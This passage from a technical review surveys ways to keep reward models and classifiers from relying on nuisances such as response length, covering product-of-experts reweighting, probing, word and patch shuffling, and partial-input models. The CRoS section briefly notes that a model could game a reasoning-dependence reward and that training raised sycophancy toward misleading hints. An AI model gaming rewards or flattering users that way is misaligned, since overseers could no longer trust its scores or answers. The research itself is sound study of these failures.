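Nuisance loss has a much simpler effect. If the removal destroys everything useful, the component predicts 50% for every pair and reweighting changes nothing, as in the earlier example of a component that sees no input. The product of experts also gives the same gradient as ordinary training, so the main evaluator ends up as biased as it would have been without the component. Puli and colleagues describe this extreme case and conclude that the resulting model would be no less robust than an ordinary one.

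So leakage can make the evaluator worse than it was without the correction, while nuisance loss at worst wastes effort. An engineer who is unsure how strongly to corrupt the input should therefore lean toward corrupting it more. The main danger in doing so is that a team may believe it has dealt with length bias when the component never captured it.

This advice assumes that a component with no useful information in its input will predict 50%, but an overconfident component won't. Clark and colleagues warn that the component can overfit because it trains on the same examples as the main model. A component that has memorized its training labels gives them all high probabilities, which shrinks the gradient on every training example, even if its input contains no usable content.

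Xiong and colleagues found that existing components were poorly calibrated: their stated probabilities did not match how often they were right. Fitting a small correction to those probabilities before using them in a product of experts raised accuracy on a fact-checking challenge set from 62.0% to 65.9%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary test data from 84.0% to 87.1%, recovering what had been lost there. The improvements were inconsistent on images. Still, calibration takes little compute, and it changes neither what the component sees nor how the main evaluator trains.

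### Corrected models still encode the nuisance

These rules are meant to stop the main evaluator from relying on a nuisance. In a 2021 experiment on small language models, they made the models' internal representations contain more of the nuisance.

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov trained versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, on two sentence-inference datasets and one fact-checking dataset. They trained some versions normally and others with a product of experts, debiased focal loss or a related method that softens the training targets, using various blinded components. They then trained a probe, in this case a linear classifier, on each model's representation of a sentence pair to detect a known nuisance, such as whether every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

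Besides the probe's accuracy, they measured compression, which is how much the representation shortens a message listing the right answers. A higher number means that the nuisance is easier to extract. For word overlap on MNLI, one of the two inference datasets, the results were:

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on the task | 1.9 | 77.4% | not tested |
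| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased models (range) | 3.6–4.9 | 90.9–93.6% | 53.2–75.3% |

All the debiased models did better on the examples designed to fool them, but the overlap was also easier to extract from them. Raising γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss, which strengthens the correction, made the overlap even easier to extract.

The pattern has exceptions. On the other inference dataset, two debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary one and still improved on the hard examples. Across seven combinations of dataset and nuisance, the correlation between robustness and extractability was positive in six, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative in one. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so the exact values mean little. The finding that correction does not generally remove the nuisance is more secure. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in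 *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the probing on MNLI and again found higher compression in models debiased by reweighting, by a product of experts and by the target-softening method.

Lyu and colleagues explain that these methods change how a model gets from the nuisance to a label, without removing the nuisance. The independence test suggests that the nuisance might become easier to find, because a model has to compute the component's prediction before it can cancel it. Joshi and colleagues' point about word overlap gives another reason, which is that a good model has to represent a feature it needs in combination with others.

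For a reward model, this makes correcting the scores and removing the information separate goals. An evaluator can encode which response is longer without adding points for length, and it often should encode this, for instance when the user has asked for a short answer. Mendelson and Belinkov say that making a feature easier to extract is not necessarily bad. It could matter if developers later fine-tune the evaluator on new preferences in which length again predicts the winner, because the evaluator could readily use the length information it already encodes. Their experiments did not test this.

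Methods that target the representation directly can reduce what a probe finds. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to give similar representations to examples that share a label but differ in the nuisance, and different representations to examples that share the nuisance but not the label. Compression for overlap fell to 2.8, from 3.3 with ordinary training. The probe was still 85% accurate on a balanced test, so most of the information remained.

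### Does down-weighting waste good examples?

Clark and colleagues objected that their own method effectively shrinks the training set, because the main model learns little from examples the blinded component already predicts well. Those examples can still be useful. If the longer of two responses is also the more accurate one, the pair is good evidence about accuracy, even though length alone predicts the preference.

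Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, measured how often this might matter. They took examples that both a biased model and an ordinarily trained BERT classified correctly. To see which words each model relied on, they deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the correct label's score changed. In one example, the biased model relied mostly on the word "never", while BERT also used the related words in both sentences.

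The two models relied on clearly different words in around a third of these examples in three of the four settings, and in close to half in the fourth. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting all of these examples wastes data. They also concede that a model can differ from the biased one and still use some other bias, so their figures are better read as an upper limit on the waste.

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned this into a training method. For each example they compute how strongly each word influences the main model and the biased model, then take the cosine similarity ρ between the two sets of influences. In slightly simplified form, the loss is

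loss = ρ · (product-of-experts loss) + α(1 − ρ) · (ordinary loss)

where α is a constant. When the two models rely on the same words, ρ is near 1 and the usual correction applies. When they rely on different words, the main model learns from the example almost as if there were no biased model.

The gains were small. On the fact-checking challenge set, the method scored 67.0%, compared with 65.2% for a fixed mixture of the two losses using the same biased model. The standard deviations across six runs were about two points. On the word-overlap challenge set, the method matched a plain product of experts at 68.1%, and it scored higher on ordinary test data, with 82.8% compared with 81.1%. Modarressi and colleagues tested only BERT-base and name the high variance between runs as the main limitation.

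Comparing influences also does little about leakage. If the component and the main evaluator both rely on the word "hormone", their influences match, ρ is high, and the correction suppresses the content just as before. The method protects good examples only when the main evaluator uses evidence that the component does not.

Researchers are still reweighting preference pairs in 2026, though not always with a blinded component. Wang and colleagues calculate how reweighting individual pairs would change a reward model's behaviour and choose the weights accordingly. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites responses during training without changing their meaning, measures how far the reward model's preference moves, and gives less weight to the pairs where it moves most. This measures the evaluator's own reliance on style, so a pair does not lose weight merely because a cruder model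 could have predicted the winner.

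## Shuffling words and image patches

Puli and colleagues tested shuffling on photographs and sentences, and in most of their experiments it worked about as well as labelling the nuisance. Reward models are a harder case because much of a long answer's content lies in which words it uses, regardless of their order.

### The procedure

For text, Puli and colleagues cut each sentence into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and put the runs in random order. With n = 1, every word moves independently, while n = 3 keeps groups of three together. If the sentence doesn't divide evenly, the short leftover run also gets a random position. They shuffle before the tokenizer splits words into fragments, so the words stay whole. They then train the blinded component on the shuffled sentences with the ordinary labels.

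In their example, shuffling can turn "Jon speaks but Bob does not" into "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which uses the same words to state the opposite.

| Survives word shuffling | Lost or damaged |
|---|---|
| Length | Who did what to whom |
| Vocabulary, including technical terms | What a "not" applies to |
| Numerals and names | The order of an argument |
| The number of bold marks and bullets | Where those marks stand, and so the layout |

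The left column mixes nuisances with content. The component is supposed to learn length and bullets, but a numeral may well be the answer to the question. The right column depends on how far the words can move. Shuffling within each sentence keeps the sentences in order, so the outline of an argument survives. Shuffling across a whole response destroys the outline, but it also scatters the bullets, so a list no longer looks like one.

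For images, the same method cuts the picture into square patches and rearranges them. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Rearranging them destroys the outline of a bird, but a patch of water still looks like water.

### Results on images

In the Waterbirds image dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the nuisance. In one version, 90% of the training birds appear on the matching background, and the test set reverses this relationship. Puli and colleagues trained a blinded component on corrupted images and used it for inverse reweighting.

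They repeated this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an abnormal heart. In training, 90% of the abnormal images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another, so a model could do well by recognising the source. The test set again reversed the pattern.

Another experiment used Just Train Twice, which trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and repeats them many times in the training data for a second model. Here the score is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

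| Input to the blinded component | Waterbirds, reweighting | X-rays, reweighting | Waterbirds, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the nuisance | 87.2% | 81.7% | not tested |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% | 89.0% |
| Centre of image masked | 86.9% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| Gaussian noise added | 82.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
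| Random crop | 73.7% | 59.9% | 75.0% |
| Whole image | below 70% | not reported | 86.5% |
| No component (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

On Waterbirds, patch shuffling did almost as well as knowing the background of every training image. On the X-rays it recovered about 70% of the possible gain.

Noise and cropping were meant as baselines, since neither targets the content. Noise did surprisingly well on Waterbirds with reweighting. Puli and colleagues explain that the background fills most of the image while the bird occupies a few neighbouring patches, so a model can average away the noise more easily over a large area of water than over a beak. But the result is fragile. With Just Train Twice, noise did slightly worse than ordinary training, and the worst group's accuracy was 0% at three of the four noise levels tested.

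They also measured leakage directly, using a version of Waterbirds in which the background does not predict the bird, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the bird itself. A model scored 86% on whole images, 73% with 56-pixel patches, 64% with 28-pixel patches and 57% with 7-pixel patches. Small patches hide most of the bird but not quite all of it, since details such as small beaks can fit inside a patch.

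Leaked information does less harm if the component that receives it doesn't use it. On the original data, components given patches smaller than 28 pixels predicted the label at least 85% of the time, far more often than they could have from the bird alone, so they must have relied mostly on the background. Even 56-pixel patches, which leak a lot, gave a final accuracy of 84.9%.

Shuffling destroys some nuisances along with the content. Puli and colleagues tested pictures of handwritten digits surrounded by coloured patches. The colour at each position was a clue to the digit, but shuffling would have moved the colours, so they masked the digit instead. This gave 71.1%, compared with 51.7% for ordinary training. They also give the example of dogs that often appear in photographs of cows. The dog is a nuisance, but shuffling breaks up its shape along with the cow's.

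### Results on sentences

For text, Puli and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. They tested it on HANS, a challenge set designed to detect models that rely on shared words. "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge" share every word, but neither follows from the other.

They compared n-gram shuffling with premise masking, which hides the first sentence entirely.

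| Input to the blinded component | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the known nuisances | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| Shuffled three-word runs | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Second sentence only | 64.5% | 65.2% |

Ordinary training scored 63.6%. Shuffling beats masking here because a component needs both sentences as input to detect that they share words. The differences are small, however, and standard deviations over four runs were as high as 1.9 points, so shuffling's slight lead over the known labels in the product of experts is not meaningful.

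The run length n is a compromise because long runs preserve more of the meaning, while short ones destroy nuisances that take the form of phrases. The scores showed no clear pattern. With debiased focal loss, runs of two or three words scored about 68.5%, single words 66.5% and runs of four 65.0%. With a product of experts, all four lengths scored between 65.7% and 66.7%.

Shuffling single words gave the highest worst-group accuracy in another test, which used Just Train Twice and treated negation words as the nuisance. It reached 74.3%, compared with 72.1% with premise masking, 71.3% when the first model received intact text and 67.9% with ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 82.4% with ordinary training to 79.7% with shuffling.

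The benefits did not carry over well to other test sets. On the first round of ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, shuffling raised accuracy from 23.1% to about 25%, which is still worse than guessing randomly among three labels. On a set of minimally edited sentences, shuffling made no real difference.

### From classifiers to reward models

All of these models are classifiers with fixed labels. No reward model or AI judge with a shuffled-input component appears to have been published, so direct evidence that shuffling helps a reward model is missing. Ng and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on debiasing reward models, list length penalties, products of experts, separate outputs for length, ensembles and rewritten training examples, but not shuffling. The most similar model is the reward model of Shen and colleagues, whose blinded component receives noise.

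One reason to expect worse results on preference data is that the nuisance is weaker there. In Waterbirds the background matches the bird at least 90% of the time, so a component gains little from using whatever it can still detect of the bird. In the preference datasets described earlier, the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the time. With 14-pixel patches, the bird alone gave 58% accuracy. A content leak of that size would be negligible next to the background in Waterbirds, but it would be about as useful as length in preference data, and a component trained to predict the label would use both.

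Puli and colleagues tested one weaker nuisance, a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird 75% of the time. Just Train Twice with patch shuffling reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 78.6% when the first model used whole images. So shuffling can help even when the nuisance is weaker, at least when the shuffled input reveals as little content as small image patches do.

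### When the answer is a word

Shuffled text leaks more content, because a telling word such as "hormone" in the autumn answer survives at any n, as does a date, a surname or the final number in a maths solution. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that their text shuffling does not corrupt the content in individual words.

Compare a pair in which only the order differs:

- The green pigment fades and reveals the yellow one.
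- The yellow pigment fades and reveals the green one.

The first sentence is right and the second is wrong. They contain the same nine words, so with n = 1 their shuffled versions are indistinguishable, and no component, however large, could do better than chance on this pair. With n = 3, the first sentence breaks into "The green pigment", "fades and reveals" and "the yellow one", while the second yields "The yellow pigment" and "the green one". A component can then learn that "green pigment" marks the right answer, so the content leaks at the larger n.

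Real pairs of responses almost never share all their words, so how much content a shuffled component can learn depends on the subject. Shuffling hides content poorly when correctness usually depends on naming the right thing. It should work better for errors of logic, such as confusing cause and effect, provided the vocabulary doesn't change along with the logic.

### How much meaning models recover from scrambled text

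A component may also reconstruct the original order or infer the text's meaning. Researchers have studied this mainly by giving shuffled text to models trained on normal text.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI example in 100 different ways. For 98.7% of examples, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version. Chance inflates that figure, since the model had 100 attempts at a three-way choice. A better measure is how often the model stayed correct after shuffling, which was about 71% of the shuffled versions of examples it originally got right. Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled examples that the model had got right, and scored 58% and 38%.

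This could reflect recovered meaning or just shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran similar tests on eight newer language models in November. They report the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps, where 100% means no loss and 0% means guessing. With the words shuffled, four open-weight models kept 32% to 52% on MNLI. On ANLI, which has fewer superficial cues, they kept at most 27%, and two of them were close to or below chance on some rounds.

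Memorisation of test questions did not explain the difference. Models did no better on corrupted examples whose source text appeared in public pretraining data than on other corrupted examples. When the researchers removed nouns instead of shuffling words, all eight models also kept more of their accuracy on new examples written in the style of MNLI than on new ones without its cues.

This is mostly good news for blinding, because the blinded component is supposed to learn shortcuts. Much of the accuracy that survives shuffling on MNLI comes from nuisance features, and the ANLI result is probably closer to how much content leaks through. But the result depends heavily on the task. In the same study, shuffling did the most damage to judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical, while judgments of whether a film review is positive mostly survived, since words like "brilliant" and "dull" signal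 the reviewer's opinion in any order.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They shuffled all the words in the reasoning each model had written for problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition, and made the same model answer immediately. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 88.7% when the reasoning was intact. OLMo-3.1-32B barely changed, at 77.7% and 78.0%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.3% to 62.2%. With no reasoning, none of them scored above 4%.

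The answer depended on the digits. Masking them reduced accuracy to zero, while masking the letters did not lower it. Shuffling word fragments instead of whole words also eliminated most of the accuracy. On programming problems, where the answer is a program rather than a number, shuffling the words cut accuracy from 50–63% to about 30% for two models and to nearly zero for OLMo.

These models only had to find the answer that the reasoning had reached, not judge whether it was correct. Wrong reasoning would presumably have led them to its wrong answer. A reward model's blinded component would also have to judge the answer, either by solving the problem or by having learned which answers tend to win. Still, the experiment shows that shuffling a maths solution does almost nothing to hide its conclusion.

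### Whether stronger models weaken the blind

Restoring the exact order of a text is harder than getting the gist. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, to unscramble English sentences. After a full shuffle, the models exactly restored about 23% of short sentences (about 12 words on average) but only 1% of long ones (about 47 words). When words moved only within windows of three, the models restored 25% of the long sentences and 17% of the short ones. An engineer who wants to hide the word order of long sentences should therefore let words move far. Very light shuffling hides almost nothing. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports that moving 5% of the words by up to five positions reduced a language model's accuracy by only 0.6%.

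Larger models can be very good at unscrambling text. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues scrambled the letters inside every word, and GPT-4 removed 95% of the resulting errors. However, the words stayed in order, so the surrounding sentence helped to identify each one, and shuffling the words removes that context.

Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested twelve models on fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one correct order. When the models answered directly, they restored the order of between 12% and 31% of the expressions. They often explained the meaning correctly while getting the order wrong. Writing out reasoning first helped most models and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%.

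Size seems to matter less. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared two OLMo 3 models trained on the same data, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. With all nouns removed, the smaller model kept 68% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and 14% on ANLI, and the larger kept 70% and 19%. Models also show little sign of progress on shuffled MNLI since 2021. Sinha and colleagues' figures imply that RoBERTa-large kept roughly 60% of its above-chance accuracy, more than any of the four open-weight models tested in 2026, although RoBERTa had been trained on MNLI and so had learned the dataset's shortcuts.

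A stronger model does bring more knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models also did well on corrupted questions from a biomedical benchmark that lacks MNLI's cues, because they could answer many of them from prior knowledge. A blinded component built on a strong language model could likewise recognise "chlorophyll" as the right word for autumn leaves without reconstructing any sentences. It would need few training examples to connect that recognition with the annotators' choices, whereas a small model trained from scratch would have to learn the connection topic by topic.

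So stronger pretrained models probably do make shuffling a weaker blind, more because of what they know than because they are good at unscrambling. A sensible design would use a small component that gives a score directly, without writing out reasoning first. None of these studies trained a model to predict preferences from shuffled responses, which is what a blinded component would do, and training on shuffled text might improve recovery beyond the levels measured here.

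Some researchers use shuffling without any blinded component. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) trains the main model to label shuffled text as invalid. Sinha and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled text. The share of MNLI examples with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal text did not fall. But a model can satisfy this kind of training just by detecting that a sentence is scrambled, and still use the same shortcuts as before on normal text.

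### Rewards from scrambled reasoning

The closest thing to a shuffled reward is in *CRoS* (October 2026), which targets reasoning rather than style. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, contributes to the answer. A model can settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it, and a reward for correct answers would be the same whether or not the reasoning contributed.

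They split the reasoning into lines and treat each line as a step. They then draw two random orders that differ enough from the original, and use a frozen copy of the model from before training to calculate how likely the answer is after each version. The score is

F = ℓ(original reasoning) − average of ℓ(reordered reasoning)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the words in the answer. A high score means that reordering the steps made the answer less likely. During training, the score only ranks correct responses to the same question against one another, so a wrong answer earns nothing for depending on its reasoning.

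By design, the content of each step stays the same. Earlier measures deleted steps or inserted mistakes, so a change in the answer could simply reflect the missing or false information. To check this, Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the reasoning. Depending on its position, the score of a deletion-based measure ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, while the reordering score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12.

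The formula resembles the correction rule that subtracts a blinded component's score, except that the same frozen model scores both versions and no model is trained on the scrambled text. Both versions have the same length, vocabulary and numerals, so any effect these have regardless of order cancels out. A reward model corrected this way would lose its length bonus, but it would also lose the credit it gives for naming the right pigment. The corrected score would reflect only the effect of order, which is just one part of content.

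Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on a logic puzzle and a number game. On five unseen kinds of puzzle it scored 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded only correct answers and 43.8% for the best alternative measure. When a planted hint had changed its answer, the model also acknowledged the hint in its reasoning more often, 34.0% of the time compared with 18.8% when only correct answers were rewarded.

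These gains are a little at odds with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that reordering the lines of a maths solution changed accuracy by at most about a point. If one of the lines states the answer, its position hardly matters. Both studies can be right, because they used different models and tasks, and a probability can fall without the answer changing. Chen and colleagues' result still suggests that a model could game the reward by writing reasoning that never states its conclusion. That did not happen much here, as 74% of the responses explicitly derived their answer, compared with 27% and 30% under two deletion-based rewards.

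The method had other drawbacks. The trained model followed misleading hints more often, with a sycophancy score of 0.218 compared with 0.139 for training on correct answers alone. On a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, its refusal rate fell from 68.7% to 64.9%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is also more likely to repeat whatever answer appears in that reasoning, even when it should decline to answer.

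## Masking the question, the image or the premise

Engineers can also withhold a whole part of the input and leave the remaining words in order instead of scrambling them. A model that receives only the remaining part is called a partial-input model. That part should not be enough to determine the label, as when the model gets the text without the picture or the answers without the question. If the model beats chance anyway, researchers usually conclude that it has found a nuisance. This conclusion is reasonable when the input is a single short sentence, but much less reliable when it is a long response, because the question is often obvious from the response.

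### Hypothesis-only models

The method goes back to sentence inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that three groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone in 2018. Nobody can say whether "The young boy is crying" follows from a sentence they haven't read, but the classifiers still did better than chance because the datasets contained patterns, such as particular words that crowdworkers tended to use when writing a contradiction.

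*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. On SNLI, a standard inference dataset with three labels, the paper's hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, while the same kind of model scored 88.3% when given both the premise and the hypothesis.

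Training from scratch matters, since a model trained on complete inputs may do badly on incomplete ones just because they differ from its training data. Its score would then understate how much the remaining part reveals.

A model given only part of the input can also serve as a blinded component. Clark and colleagues use a component that is not given the picture, and Puli and colleagues mask the premise.

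### Reward models that hardly need the picture

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. The researchers built the reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open model, using three preference datasets. GPT-4V supplied the preferences in VLFeedback, and people corrected flawed answers to make RLHF-V. In POVID, the rejected answers are standard answers with errors inserted.

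| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. The models trained with images lost 2.8 points when tested without them, so they too had learned to get most pairs right from the text.

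Length explains only part of this. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs, so no rule based on length alone comes close to the accuracies in the table. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. They found that one remaining cue in POVID is that the inserted errors are often descriptive details the question didn't ask for. A model can learn to reject answers with such details without checking whether the details are true.

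Cues like this don't carry over to other data. The reward models given images averaged 91.4% accuracy on test pairs from their own dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own test set but only 47.8% on RLHF-V, which is below chance.

### Measuring the reliance and correcting it

To find out how much of this drop came from the text, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model and a standard model on the same dataset and tested both on another. They split the test pairs into those the text-only model got right and those it got wrong. They then subtracted the standard model's accuracy on the second group from its accuracy on the first, a measure they call shortcut-failure degradation. It averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

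A gap that large means the two models tend to fail on the same pairs, as they would if both relied on the text. But they could also share failures because some pairs are hard or mislabelled for any model, and because both started from the same weights. Even a standard model that made good use of the images would probably show some gap, so the 39.5 points likely overstate the reliance on text.

The correction trains both models side by side. Each pair's loss in the standard model gets the weight

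w = L_text / (L_text + L_full)

where L_text and L_full are the two models' current losses on that pair. Suppose the standard model is undecided, with a loss of 0.693. If the text-only model gives the right answer 90%, its loss is 0.105 and the weight is 0.13. If it gives the right answer 10%, its loss is 2.303 and the weight rises to 0.77.

This rule is gentler than inverse reweighting because the weight cannot exceed 1. The weight also depends on the standard model's own loss. A pair that both models get equally wrong, perhaps because it is mislabeled, gets a weight of 0.5, whereas inverse reweighting would give it one of the largest weights in the dataset.

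Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets. The correction also helped when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers. Without any selection, the score on MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, was 43.4. Selection by the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

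Some of what the text-only model learns must be about content, because an answer that contradicts itself is bad whatever the picture shows. The rule also reduces the weight of pairs with such answers. The gain on unfamiliar data suggests that, in these datasets, this did less harm than the shortcuts had.

### Maths reward models without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the input of reward models that judge mathematical solutions. They did this only at test time, after the models had trained on complete inputs.

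In the main experiment, a language model wrote several solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions for the two Skywork reward models, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote them for the two Llama-based ones. The table gives the average share of correct answers on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

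| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, scores outcomes | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, scores steps | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Deleting the question removed 0.4 of the 2.1 points gained by using the smaller Skywork reward model, or about a fifth. For the Llama model that scores outcomes, it removed 3.0 of 10.4 points, or nearly 30%. The Skywork differences are small enough to be partly noise, and on MATH500 the smaller model did slightly better without the question (86.0% compared with 85.4%).

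Xu and colleagues also measured how much the scores themselves changed, using the smaller Skywork model. Deleting the question changed the scores least, substituting another problem's question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. The researchers did not repeat the selection experiment with altered numbers.

### Do these evaluators ignore the problem?

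Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. A more innocent explanation is that solutions restate the question. For instance, a made-up solution might read, "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, so he has 12 − 5 = 7 left." Anyone can infer the question from this solution, so deleting the question removes almost no information.

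The results for mismatched questions count against the strong conclusion that evaluators ignore the question. An evaluator that did so would pick the same solution whichever question it was given. Giving the Llama reward models the wrong question eliminated the entire benefit of selection, so these models clearly do use the question when they have one.

The results with altered numbers are also weak evidence of a defect. If the number of Tom's apples is changed to 31, a previously correct solution becomes wrong and its score should fall. Xu and colleagues report only the size of the score changes, so it is unclear whether the scores of such solutions fell.

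Reward models for chat also respond to the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs each of four responses with a different prompt written to suit it. For example, one prompt suits a formal, terse definition and another suits a casual explanation for teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on this benchmark, and an older Skywork model scored 64.7%.

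Still, a model can use the question without understanding it. It might only be checking whether the numbers in the solution appear in the question. An experiment could test this by changing the question's meaning while keeping its numbers. For example, Tom could give away 5 apples in one version of his problem and receive 5 more in the other, with "12 − 5 = 7" and "12 + 5 = 17" as the two solutions to compare. Both are correct arithmetic on the same numbers. An evaluator that understands the problem will score the first solution higher when Tom gives apples away and the second higher when he receives them. One that only checks coherence or matches numbers will favor the same solution in both versions.

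In a second test, researchers could rewrite ordinary solutions so that they no longer restate the facts of the problem, then delete the question again. If deletion now hurts performance much more, restatement explains most of the original result. Xu and colleagues ran neither test, and until someone does, restatement seems at least as good an explanation as theirs.

### A partial-input model can miss the nuisance

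A partial-input model can fail even when the data contain nuisances. Feng and colleagues showed this by copying each SNLI example three times, once with each label, and replacing the premise in each copy with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model sees each hypothesis with all three labels and can do no better than chance, while a model that also sees the premise can copy the answer from it.

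A premise-only model would detect that trick, so they built one that no partial-input model can detect. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and only the combination determines the label. For example, A with B means the hypothesis follows, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neither. A, B, D and F each appear with all three labels, so neither the premise nor the hypothesis is enough to predict the label from its code word alone.

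Something similar happens in the untampered data. When Feng and colleagues also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The training data include several premises about children smiling at a camera, each paired with a hypothesis about crying and labelled as a contradiction. The model learned this pattern, which depends on both the premise word and the hypothesis.

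Some reward model biases depend on both the prompt and the response. One of the biases Shinoda and colleagues measure is overlap, the share of a response's words that also appear in the prompt. A component that receives only the response cannot compute overlap, so it cannot correct for it.

The feature that shouldn't affect the score can also be in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave higher rewards under the white and male versions. Scoring under the white version instead of the black one raised rewards by 0.331 points for responses written for the white version and by 0.153 for those written for the black version. A component given only the response would produce the same score under both prompts and miss this bias.

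### A partial-input model can work out what is missing

A model that sees only part of the input can answer correctly without using a shortcut. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four language models the answer choices from three multiple-choice benchmarks, but not the questions. The models did better than always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model, reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense.

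The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the tests. They then had each model write a question to fit the choices and answer it, which worked about as well as choosing an answer directly. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had picked the right answer and its invented question was answerable from the choices. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original.

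Inferring the missing question can't explain all of the success. When an invented question was answerable but didn't match the original, a person answering it using a search engine scored only 29.3%, little better than guessing. The rest presumably comes from cues in the choices, such as differences in style. On HellaSwag, for example, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

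The choices in these tests are short, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. A current model should find it much easier to guess the question from a full-length response. Both of the autumn answers, for example, are obviously about why leaves change colour. A component that can't see the prompt could therefore judge the "autumn hormone" nearly as well as an evaluator that can, and content would leak into its score. Masking the prompt hides much more when the response is like "Yes, on the left", which is right or wrong only in relation to the prompt.

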